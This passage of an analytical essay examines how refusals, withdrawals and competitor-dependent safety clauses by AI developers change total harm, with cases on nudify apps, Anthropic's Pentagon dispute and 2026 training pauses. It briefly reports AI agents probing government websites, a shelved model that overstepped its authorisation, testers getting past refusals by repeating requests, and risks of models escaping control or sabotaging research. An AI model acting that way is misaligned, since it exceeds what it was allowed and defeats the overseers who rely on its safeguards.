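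The comparison with e-cigarettes supports vetted access more than age-checked adult content. An e-cigarette supplies nicotine, which is most of what a smoker wants, and vetted access gives an approved researcher the help she was looking for. But age-checked adult content that shows invented people doesn't satisfy someone who wants to humiliate a real person.

### Reaching the remaining demand

If a buyer won't accept any safe product, reducing the harm means making the unsafe one harder to get or riskier to use, or making its seller pay for the damage. The best evidence on these measures comes from undressing apps.

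Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. NewsIreland.EU reports that nine of the ten leading sites were still available on the afternoon the ban took effect, and the only one that appeared to be gone was governed by Estonian law. One day is too short to judge a ban, but enforcement has started badly. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed regulators fifteen months after the deadline, and appointments in 11 other countries were temporary, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*.

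A direct warning worked faster in Australia. Al Jazeera's *Australia clamps downs on ‘nudify’ sites used for AI-generated child abuse* (2025) reports that three sites, which together had 100,000 Australian visits a month, withdrew from the country after the internet regulator contacted them. The withdrawals show that some operators respond to legal pressure, but not how many of their Australian users gave up and how many went to other sites.

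Closing sites one at a time may have little lasting effect. MrDeepFakes, a large forum for fake sexual videos, shut down in 2025, yet traffic to the ten sites that Indicator tracks still rose. Lakatos, in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, describes an industry that adapted after some of its members were shut down. An earlier ISD study, *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*, found that new versions of a tool quickly appear after the old one is removed, often using its name to attract users.

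App stores, search engines and advertising companies can affect many sellers at once. In March 2026, ISD could easily find undressing apps in Apple's and Google's stores, but by June the same searches no longer brought them up. This suggests that the stores acted, but it doesn't show that fewer people made the images. Indicator counted more than 25,000 advertisements for undressing tools on Meta's services during 2025, despite Meta's policy against them. On the first day of the EU ban, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

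Removing the sites from search results would probably discourage new users more than established ones. Search engines supply 25% of visits to the ten largest sites, while 52% of visitors go there directly. Direct visitors must first have found the site somehow, possibly through search, so removal could eventually reduce visits by more than 25%. Some of them found it through recommendations from people the sites reward. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) examined six Reddit communities and found that two-thirds of the users who mentioned an undressing app had also posted a referral link.

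Payment companies have limited control. ISD found that many sites display familiar payment logos but send customers through cryptocurrency services, which avoids banks' checks. Some sites, and most of the Telegram bots that make these images, accept Telegram's own currency. Users can buy it through Apple's and Google's app stores, so Apple and Google could block one way to pay.

Hosting looks more promising, because ISD found that connected groups run many of the sites and that the sites rely on a few technical suppliers. Of the ten sites in Indicator's sample, five used Cloudflare services and six let visitors log in with a Google account. An operator refused by one supplier could probably move to a competitor, but if the main suppliers all refused at once, it would have to replace several services at the same time.

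Lawsuits can also make the seller pay for some of the damage. Plaintiffs have accused xAI of failing to install "industry-standard guardrails", and Vergnolle mentions an accusation that it trained Grok on child sexual abuse material. Even before courts decide such claims, a company with valuable assets and a well-known owner has reason to take precautions. An anonymous operator paid in cryptocurrency has much less reason to, because a victim may never learn whom to sue.

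When a modified open-weight model causes harm, a court might have to divide responsibility among the original developer, the company that removed the safeguards, and the user. Making Abliteration liable could encourage it to vet its customers. But no seller, host or payment company can cut off a person running a downloaded copy at home, so the law can only punish what that person does with it.

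## What happens when a responsible developer refuses or withdraws

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its models without limits, and by the end of February OpenAI had accepted a contract with the department. Whether Anthropic's refusal achieved anything beyond losing a customer depends on how much of the missing supply other developers replace and how much harm their products do.

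### The replacement rate

The *replacement rate* is the fraction of withheld supply that other suppliers replace. If a developer stops selling 100 uses and other companies sell 80 more as a result, the rate is 80%. The replacement rate resembles the diversion ratio, but it counts every other supplier and starts from a loss of supply instead of a gain in sales.

The rate is easiest to work out for a uniform good such as wheat, which many farmers sell at a single price. Suppose one small farmer stops selling. The price rises slightly, so other farmers sell more and buyers buy less. The price stops rising when these two changes together equal the missing wheat.

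Let S be the supply elasticity, the percentage by which other farmers' sales rise when the price rises by 1%. Let E be the percentage by which purchases fall, which is the demand elasticity without its minus sign. The farmer is small, so the other farmers' sales are nearly the whole market and the two percentages apply to almost the same quantity. If the price rises by p%:

extra supply from others = S × p

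fall in purchases = E × p

replacement rate = (S × p) / (S × p + E × p) = S / (S + E)

With a supply elasticity of 4 and a demand elasticity of 1, the replacement rate is 4/5, or 80%. In a market of 1,000 tonnes, a farmer who withholds 10 tonnes removes 1% of the supply. The price rises by 0.2%, other farmers sell 8 tonnes more, and buyers purchase 2 tonnes less.

Other sellers replace none of the withdrawn supply if they cannot expand (S is zero), and all of it if buyers will pay any price (E is zero). The withdrawing seller's size doesn't appear in the formula, so a small seller can't argue that its contribution is too small to matter. Withholding 10 tonnes reduces consumption by 2 tonnes, and withholding 1 tonne reduces it by 0.2.

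AI models vary much more than wheat does, and often only a few companies can supply what a customer wants. In the two-firm model, if the responsible firm leaves, the unsafe firm's sales rise by only *g*/2 for each unit withdrawn, or 40% of the lost supply when *g* is 0.8, because without a competitor it earns more by raising its price than by serving everyone. Several unsafe firms competing for the same customers would replace more of the lost supply. Nobody has measured these elasticities for AI, so the 80% used below is illustrative.

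### Withdrawing a product and refusing a function

A developer that stops supplying one use removes its own harm and adds the harm of whatever replaces it:

change in total harm = (replacement rate × rivals' harm per use) − own harm per use

The same replacement rate can give opposite answers for two decisions that look alike:

| | Own harm | Rivals' harm | Change in total harm per use withheld |
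|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a safer product | 1 | 5 | −1 + 0.8 × 5 = +3 |
| Refusing a hazardous function | 1 | 1 | −1 + 0.8 × 1 = −0.2 |

In the first case, the developer takes a well-guarded chatbot off the market, and most of its customers move to a chatbot that does five times as much harm. In the second, it refuses to make fake nude pictures of real people. Such a picture would humiliate the person equally whichever company's software made it, so the rivals' harm per use is also 1. One customer in five gives up instead of going to a rival, so total harm falls a little.

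Withdrawing the safer product reduces harm only if the replacement rate is below 20%, so "someone else will do it" is a serious objection to withdrawal. Refusing the hazardous function reduces harm at any replacement rate below 100%, provided that the rivals' version is no worse, so the same objection implies at most that the refusal does little good. If the rivals' version is worse, with a harm of 1.5, the refusal raises total harm by 0.2. This could happen with help for security researchers, if the responsible developer would have monitored them and the rival doesn't.

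A refusal can also drive away a customer's ordinary business. Suppose that for every hazardous use, the customer makes 20 ordinary ones, which cause 0.02 units of harm each with the responsible product and 0.1 with the rival's. If the customer moves everything to the rival, the ordinary uses add 20 × 0.08 = 1.6 units of harm, eight times the 0.2 units the refusal prevented. The refusal increases total harm if such a customer makes more than 2.5 ordinary uses per hazardous one. A refusal therefore does the most good when the customer loses one function but keeps using the responsible product for the rest.

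A developer may care about more than total harm. It can think it wrong to help with something however likely a competitor is to help instead, just as someone can refuse to drive a getaway car without first estimating how easily the robbers will find another driver. But it can't then claim to have prevented the harm.

### What keeps replacement below 100%

A rival whose chips are already busy needs more computing capacity to serve another company's former customers, so its supply elasticity is low in the short run. With a supply elasticity of 0.25 and a demand elasticity of 1, the replacement rate is 20%, and withdrawing the safer product leaves total harm unchanged at first. Once rivals have built more data centres and the supply elasticity has risen to 4, each withheld use of the safer product adds 3 units of harm. The shortage may end sooner if the withdrawing developer rented its chips,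 because their owner can rent them to a rival.

Differences in quality between models matter too, particularly for misuse. Suppose a criminal succeeds in 10% of his attacks with the best model and 4% with the next best. If the best model's developer refuses him and he makes just as many attempts with the other model, the replacement rate is 100% for uses but only 40% for successful attacks. The formula should use the rate for successful attacks.

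Switching also takes time. A firm that has built software around one model has to rewrite its instructions, repeat its tests and negotiate a new contract. Few business teams in the survey mentioned earlier had changed supplier in the past year, but the teams surveyed could choose to stay. If their supplier withdrew, they would all have to switch or do without, so the eventual replacement rate could be high.

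### How long a refusal delays a dangerous capability

A refusal can still be worthwhile if competitors take time to replace the product. Suppose a hazardous function would cause 100 units of harm a month, and nobody else can offer it for six months, after which competitors replace it fully. Refusing to offer it prevents 600 units of harm in those six months and none afterward, unless potential victims use the time to protect themselves, in which case some of the benefit lasts. The average replacement rate over two years is 75%.

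A criminal who is refused by the developers of closed models can get a comparable model without safeguards once an open-weight model catches up. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that this takes about four months, using an index that combines many tests of ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which no model was clearly better. The lag rises to six months if the open-weight model must score higher, rather than just close enough that the difference might be chance. An earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

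The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. Closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, and the index doesn't include these.

A model's general ability only roughly indicates how dangerous it is in a particular area. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI tested hacking directly in July 2026, using 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from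 six to ten for the open-weight models it tested in 2025.

Safeguards barely slowed AISI's testers. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some tasks, but the testers got past this by repeating the request a few times. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so the price would not deter many attackers. However, the networks had no active defenders, and AISI doesn't think its results predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large advances of April 2026.

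Later findings are consistent with open-weight models trailing closed ones by about half a year. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, led the open-weight models in October and matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

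These figures give a rough idea of what Anthropic gained by restricting Mythos Preview in April. If Epoch AI's lag is counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the best open-weight model in mid-October matched the closed models of January or February. Criminals would then have gone at least six months without an unguarded equivalent of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's restriction can't account for all of that delay, because AISI found a comparable advance in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also released in April, and anyone who could defeat that model's safeguards had less need of Mythos Preview.

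Developers of open-weight models can also add to the delay, but only until they publish the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks in August to test and strengthen its safeguards. By the end of the month, Abliteration was selling its modified version of the model.

Defenders also have to use six months' warning well, because it does little for people whose software updates arrive late. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

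### When a product suddenly becomes unavailable

The best test of these ideas would be for a large AI company to withdraw a product from randomly chosen places. The closest case was in Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for four weeks from 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software fell by about half on the first two working days and then recovered. Other measures of their output showed no significant change, nor did the output of users who listed no organisation.

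Some people apparently got around the ban and kept using ChatGPT, so the quick recovery doesn't necessarily mean that they switched to another product. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, jumped in Italy on the first working day of the ban. Use of a harder-to-block version of the Tor anonymity network rose by about 9% over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky think people lost time finding a way around the ban and then went back to work. The later study *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) treats its estimates of the ban's effect as a lower bound because of such workarounds.

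*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks and found a longer-lasting effect. During the ban, Italian users' output was 6.4% lower than expected from the data for France and Portugal, and beginners' output was 15.2% lower. Average output returned to normal in the four weeks after the ban, but beginners' output did not fully recover in that time.

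Bonabi and colleagues argue that Italians had little to switch to, because Google's and Meta's models and Claude reached Europe or the wider public only after the study period. They don't consider Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had launched in February. They also looked for switching to GitHub Copilot, a paid coding assistant. If people had switched, output should have fallen less in the programming languages Copilot fully supported. It fell by 5.2% in those languages and 8.5% in the others. This difference is consistent with switching, but it is small enough to be chance.

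Neither study gives a replacement rate, because both measured people's work rather than their use of AI. They do suggest that when a product has no ready substitute, people don't fully replace it, at least if they are among those who depend on it most. A similar ban today would probably have a smaller effect, since Italians could switch to several good chatbots within minutes. But if a developer withdrew everywhere, people couldn't use a VPN to regain access.

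American age-verification laws for pornography sites give a closer parallel to withdrawing a safer product, because customers could move to a site that ignored the rules. Since January 2023, states have required these sites to verify that visitors are adults, and 25 states had such laws in force by January 2026, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). Some sites complied by checking ages or blocking visitors from those states, while others did neither.

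*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang et al., 2025) used Google data to measure how searches changed after states passed age-verification laws. It compared states that had passed these laws to weighted combinations of states that had not, with the weights chosen to match earlier search patterns. Searches for the largest compliant site fell by 51%, while searches for the largest non-compliant site rose by 48.1% and searches for VPNs rose by 23.6%.

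These percentages alone don't show what share of the lost searches went to the non-compliant site, because that depends on how many searches each site had at the start. If each had started with 100, the compliant site would have lost 51 and the non-compliant site would have gained 48, a replacement rate of 94%. If the non-compliant site had started with only 50, it would have gained 24, and the rate would be 47%. Searches are also an imperfect measure of visits, and some people who searched for a VPN presumably used it to return to the compliant site. But even a 47% replacement rate would be more than twice the 20% at which withdrawing the safer product starts to raise harm in the example above.

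### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic lost nearly all of the US Department of War's business in a dispute that began when the company refused to allow particular uses of Claude. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the department wanted access to Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic would not allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States. Talks collapsed during the winter.

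Anthropic and the department give different accounts of what Anthropic refused. In November 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. If he is right, the department had to find replacements for much more than two uses.

The department found another supplier almost at once. OpenAI had accepted a contract by 28 February, when the boycott of ChatGPT was under way. OpenAI said that its agreement also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, although the department could otherwise use its models for lawful purposes. If those limits are as strict as the ones Anthropic wanted, OpenAI did not permit the uses that Anthropic had refused. If they only restate what the law already requires, the department got from OpenAI much of what Anthropic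 had denied it.

On 3 March the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, formally barred Anthropic's products from his department's supply chain. He acted under two laws, and the company challenged each in a different court. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government could then prohibit its contractors and subcontractors from using Claude. Boeing or a small parts maker might have to drop Claude from its military work even if it used the model only to write code.

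Replacing Claude took longer than signing a new contract. The department used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks failed, according to Freedom Bunker. Its deadline for ending all activities involving Anthropic was 30 September, almost seven months after the ban. In November, Michael said the department was not using Claude for "war activities" or its supply chain.

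The courts have split. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down the designation under the first law, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. That law covers risks from "any person", so the majority did not require hostile intent. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that the judges traced the order to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term rather than to its public advocacy.

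Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence in the case, which included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms. The Department of War feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court thought this fear was reasonable. On that view, a refusal can cause harm as well as prevent it. Anthropic's supporters would reply that a model that helps with mass surveillance does more harm than one that occasionally refuses a soldier. The replacement formula can't settle this because the two sides disagree about the harm per use, which is one of its inputs.

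On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 18 November, the government opposed the request, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, since it had reversed similar rulings before. The designation that the court upheld remains in force, but contractors need to remove Claude only if the department's contracting officers tell them to in writing.

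The sceptic is right that the Pentagon still had AI after the refusal. The refusal may even have increased harm if the Pentagon's routine work moved to a model with weaker safeguards, though the tests described earlier don't establish that OpenAI's models are worse. The refusal probably prevented Claude from controlling weapons without human supervision. Whether it prevented any other model from doing so depends on how OpenAI's terms work in practice. If other suppliers conclude that they will also lose their other government business by refusing the Pentagon, more of the refused work will go to competitors the next time a developer refuses.

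### The pauses of August and September 2026

After the summer's break-ins, the two largest American developers slowed some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it says it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic says it halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

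OpenAI went further in late September, when it paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI said it would resume only when it had more safeguards in place. A few days later, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

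Rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. But companies prepare releases for months, so both models would probably have appeared at about the same time without OpenAI's pauses. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest training run.

There is no clear sign that OpenAI lost customers either. Press reports put its annual recurring revenue above $40 billion in mid-August and near $70 billion in late September. The second figure comes from unnamed sources and may not be comparable with the first, but reports like these would not normally appear if a company were losing many customers. Large losses within weeks would be unlikely anyway, because pausing the training of a future model doesn't affect people who use the current one. Rivals have no gap in supply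 to fill until the new model is late.

The shelved model is a better case for studying the replacement rate, because some customers would have bought it in October. Without it, they could keep using GPT-6 Astra, switch to a rival or wait. Only those who switched would count as replacement by other suppliers, and there are no figures for how many customers did each. The wait may have been short, since Gray Swan's tests later included a GPT-6.2 Astra. If so, the shelving was a delay while OpenAI fixed or replaced the model, and it prevented only the harm GPT-6.1 Astra would have done in the meantime.

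Even with better sales data, the August pauses would be hard to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down at about the same time, so neither company can be used as a comparison for what would have happened without a pause. The incidents that caused the pauses may also have discouraged customers or made rivals more careful.

When the danger comes from training and testing, a pause can reduce risk without affecting sales, but the benefit of a short pause is small. If a developer's risk of causing a catastrophe is 1% a year, spread evenly, pausing the dangerous work for two weeks removes about 0.04 percentage points. If the developer then does the same work under the same conditions, it has only postponed the risk. A pause helps more if the developer uses it to make the later work safer, and less if rivals use it to catch up and take more risks.

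## Safeguards that depend on what competitors do

Besides refusing or withdrawing, a responsible developer with a careless rival can keep selling its product but weaken the safeguards, on the grounds that anyone the safeguards stop will get the same help from the rival. Several leading AI companies have included a version of this argument in their safety policies.

### The argument for relaxing

Suppose the developer has a model that could help people make biological weapons, and filters that block requests for such help. The case for relaxing the filters goes as follows:

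1. A rival already offers a model with the same dangerous capability.
2. The rival's safeguards are weaker.
3. Anyone our filters stop can use the rival's model, so our filters prevent little harm.
4. Relaxing them would therefore add little harm.

If this is right, the filters are hard to justify. They cost money, delay releases and block some harmless requests, and the company could spend the same effort on something that reduces harm whatever its rivals do. The argument depends on the replacement rate for refused misuse being close to 100%. If the filters turn away 1,000 would-be attackers a year and 990 of them get the same help from the rival, relaxing the filters would help only ten more of them.

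*Marginal risk* is the risk a product adds to a stated baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) think that measuring marginal risk is generally sensible, and easier than measuring absolute risk. A company might compare its new model with its previous one, or with the tools people had in 2023. But they object to using a competitor's model as the baseline. They find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

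One problem is that every company can use the same excuse. Suppose the chance of a serious biological attack is 1% a year without AI, 5% if only one of two equally capable models is available without filters, and 5.1% if both are. With both available, each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would lower the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, even though the two models together have raised it by 4.1 points.

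Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who breathes asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to make him ill. Each mine's owner could argue that its precautions would have made no difference, yet in some jurisdictions a court would hold all five liable. An AI company that recognises a risk and later weakens its safeguards may be in a worse position, because it can't claim the harm was unforeseeable.

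### What company policies allow

By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks, which set out how they would handle severe risks from their most advanced models. At least six referred to competitors' models in this way, some more explicitly than others.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to lower its requirements for a capability it rates High or Critical if another developer releases a model with that capability but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

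In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September but kept a security provision that lets it protect a model less if public models with weaker security are about as capable. The argument for relaxing safeguards is strongest in this case, since few people would bother to steal a model if they could download one just as good.

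Meta's framework, also from February 2025, includes the comparison in its definition of danger. A model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Under a literal reading, two equally dangerous models from different companies could both fall below the threshold, because an attacker could use either. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the definition. Microsoft and Amazon compare their models with publicly available tools, which for Microsoft include open-weight models.

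Anthropic's clause grew broader. In 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. By version 2.2, in May 2025, Anthropic said it might lower its own requirements if another developer was about to reach one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic said it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

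The same document defined one of its weapons thresholds by comparing the model with the online resources available in 2023. A rival's release therefore could not make Anthropic's model count as less dangerous under that threshold, but it could still allow Anthropic to use weaker safeguards.

### Three difficult judgements

Before a company can rely on the argument, it has to judge whether the rival's model is as dangerous as its own. Companies find it hard to judge the danger of even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025, it had not yet established whether the model needed them. To assess a rival's model, a company may have to rely on published claims, which can be incomplete or exaggerated.

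The company also has to judge whether the rival's safeguards are weaker. Rivals may keep some safeguards secret, and others may not be apparent from the model's answers. Two companies can also use different techniques that work equally well. Williams and colleagues point out that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of evaluating even their own safeguards.

Finally, the company has to judge that relaxing would not meaningfully increase total risk, which requires deciding how large an increase is meaningful. The frameworks don't explain how the companies would make any of these judgements. If each judgement independently has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is about 51%.

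One company's mistake can also give others a valid reason to relax their safeguards. Suppose ten companies have equally good safeguards, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a rival's are weaker. The chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is 65%. If that company then relaxes its safeguards, the other nine can point to a rival whose safeguards really are weaker.

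OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would help only if it could measure the difference. Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overrate their own safeguards and underrate their competitors'. Suppose two companies start with safeguards of strength 10, and each underestimates the other's by 20%. They take turns relaxing their safeguards to 10% above what they think the other's strength is. The first company thinks the second's safeguards have a strength of 8, so it relaxes its own to 8.8. The second thinks the first's are now about 7, so it relaxes to 7.7. After five steps in total, the first company's safeguards are down to 5.3 and the second's to 6.0, and each company still believes its own are stronger.

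### Whether attackers would switch

A company that has judged its rival correctly can still be wrong about the third step of the argument. Williams and colleagues explain that the amount of misuse stays the same only if would-be attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together.

They question the first two conditions. An attacker may not know of a model that would help him, or may know only the most famous chatbots. Switching is probably easy in most cases, but someone used to a chatbot on a website might struggle to run an open-weight model. Suppose the filters on a popular model stop 1,000 would-be attackers a year. If 70% of them know about the weaker rival and 80% of those can use it, 560 will get help anyway, and relaxing the filters would help the other 440.

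Those 440, the people least likely to find a substitute, are probably less skilled than the rest. They may also be the people Anthropic's filters for biological weapons are meant for, because Anthropic designed those filters mainly to stop people with modest resources and expertise.

Williams and colleagues think the third condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths. One model might be better at planning an attack and another at solving the technical problems. Therefore, a company that relaxes its safeguards gives attackers a second tool to combine with the first, even if the two models are equally capable overall.

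The argument is therefore most convincing for skilled and determined attackers, who will probably find the weaker model and learn to use it. For everyone else, a company would need evidence that they switch, and the frameworks include no method for collecting it.

### Accidents and loss of control

Safeguards also protect people who aren't trying to do anything wrong. Someone who gets dangerous medical advice from a chatbot wasn't looking for it and wouldn't have gone to another chatbot to find it. In the earlier example, 100 million conversations with the responsible chatbot produced 200 seriously harmful answers. If the developer relaxed its safeguards to the unsafe chatbot's level, the same conversations would produce 1,000. The developer's own users would receive the extra 800, whatever its rival was doing. Williams and colleagues make the same point about chatbots that assist suicide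 attempts or worsen users' mental health.

The argument is weaker still when the danger is a company losing control of an AI system. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping control, adding a second with the same risk nearly doubles the total, unless the same failure would affect both. Several escaped models might also make one another more dangerous, for instance by exchanging code.

The company clauses don't separate these cases clearly. OpenAI's clause applies to any capability category the company tracks. Anthropic's footnote applied to every threshold in its policy, including the ones for automated AI research, where the main concern was that AI systems might sabotage the company's work on their own. A rival's carelessness doesn't make Anthropic's own systems less likely to do that. The argument would better support a clause that covers only misuse for which an equally capable model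 is already easy to get.

### How small increases add up

Suppose ten developers each contribute 1 unit of risk, and each decides in turn to relax its safeguards, raising its contribution to 2:

| Developer that relaxes | Total before | Total after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 11 | 10% |
| Fifth | 14 | 15 | 7% |
| Tenth | 19 | 20 | 5% |

The total doubles even though no step adds more than 10%. If the companies regard 10% as too small to be meaningful, every one of them has followed its policy. They can also repeat the process, still adding no more than 10% at each step, which takes the total from 20 to 40 in a second round and to 80 in a third.

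Later developers can more easily justify relaxing their safeguards, because the total they compare themselves with already includes the earlier increases. Williams and colleagues compare this gradual increase to the frog that fails to notice the water heating up. They also describe a faster version, in which one company relaxes its safeguards and the others all follow at once to avoid falling behind. Each could calculate that it was adding only 10% to the total, even though together they would double it overnight.

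Measuring every increase from the original total of 10 would prevent this. If the companies agreed to keep the total at or below 11, only one could relax its safeguards. But each would want to be first, and none can observe the total. A regulator or another outside body would probably have to track the risk and decide who could add to it.

The example assumes that the developers' risks add up. If an attacker needs only one willing supplier, nearly all the harm comes from the first developer to relax its safeguards, and the other nine are right that they add little. The priority is then to keep any developer from going first, and an honest mistake about a rival could be enough to make one do so.

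### The excuse in laboratory experiments

In an experiment published in 2020, the economists Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech tested whether people behave worse when they think someone else will do the harm anyway. They offered participants money to agree to the killing of a mouse. Some participants decided alone about one mouse. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and eight mice died if at least one member took the money. Significantly more people agreed in groups. The pattern was the same when the choice concerned a charity instead of mice, and the effect grew when participants repeated the experiment. People's beliefs about whether their own choice would matter largely explained the results.

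This kind of group decision can do much more damage than individual decisions, even if nobody's willingness changes. If, hypothetically, 40% of people would take the money, eight people deciding alone would kill about three mice on average. In a group of eight, all eight mice die unless everyone refuses, which would happen less than 2% of the time. Each member can also reason correctly that his own refusal would probably save nothing, because the other seven would all refuse less than 3% of the time.

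Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir tested the excuse more directly in a 2023 study. Participants could take a selfish action, and in some cases they knew another participant could take it if they didn't. When the action was considered immoral under a social norm, participants did not use the excuse. When there was no such norm, they were more likely to act selfishly if someone else could do so in their place.

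Both experiments studied individuals in a laboratory, and a company with a board, lawyers and investors may behave differently. If the second result also holds for companies, a shared norm against weakening safeguards could do a lot to stop them from using each other as an excuse. A written clause that permits weakening safeguards may make such a norm harder to establish.

### Anthropic's third version

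Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had promised to act if a model needed stronger safeguards and the company could not provide them or an adequate temporary substitute. It would replace the model with a less capable one or, if the problem was security, delete the model's parameters. It would also pause training equally capable models until its security was good enough.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy started with a high level of future safeguards, which the company could lower if competitors didn't do the same. The new policy starts with a lower level, which the company will raise only if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept the protections already in place but dropped its promise to pause. Security strong enough to stop states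 from stealing its models became a recommendation for the whole industry.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
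| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. It applies only if Anthropic concludes that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, probably because AI is doing the research.

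Anthropic's commitments to delay don't cover a close race in which one competitor is careless. If five competitors have highly capable models and only four can show that theirs are safe, Anthropic is released from its promise to match them. Even if each competitor independently had an 80% chance of providing strong evidence, the chance that all five would do so is 33%. A developer a few weeks ahead of a rival would also be free to continue, because its lead would not be clear. Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

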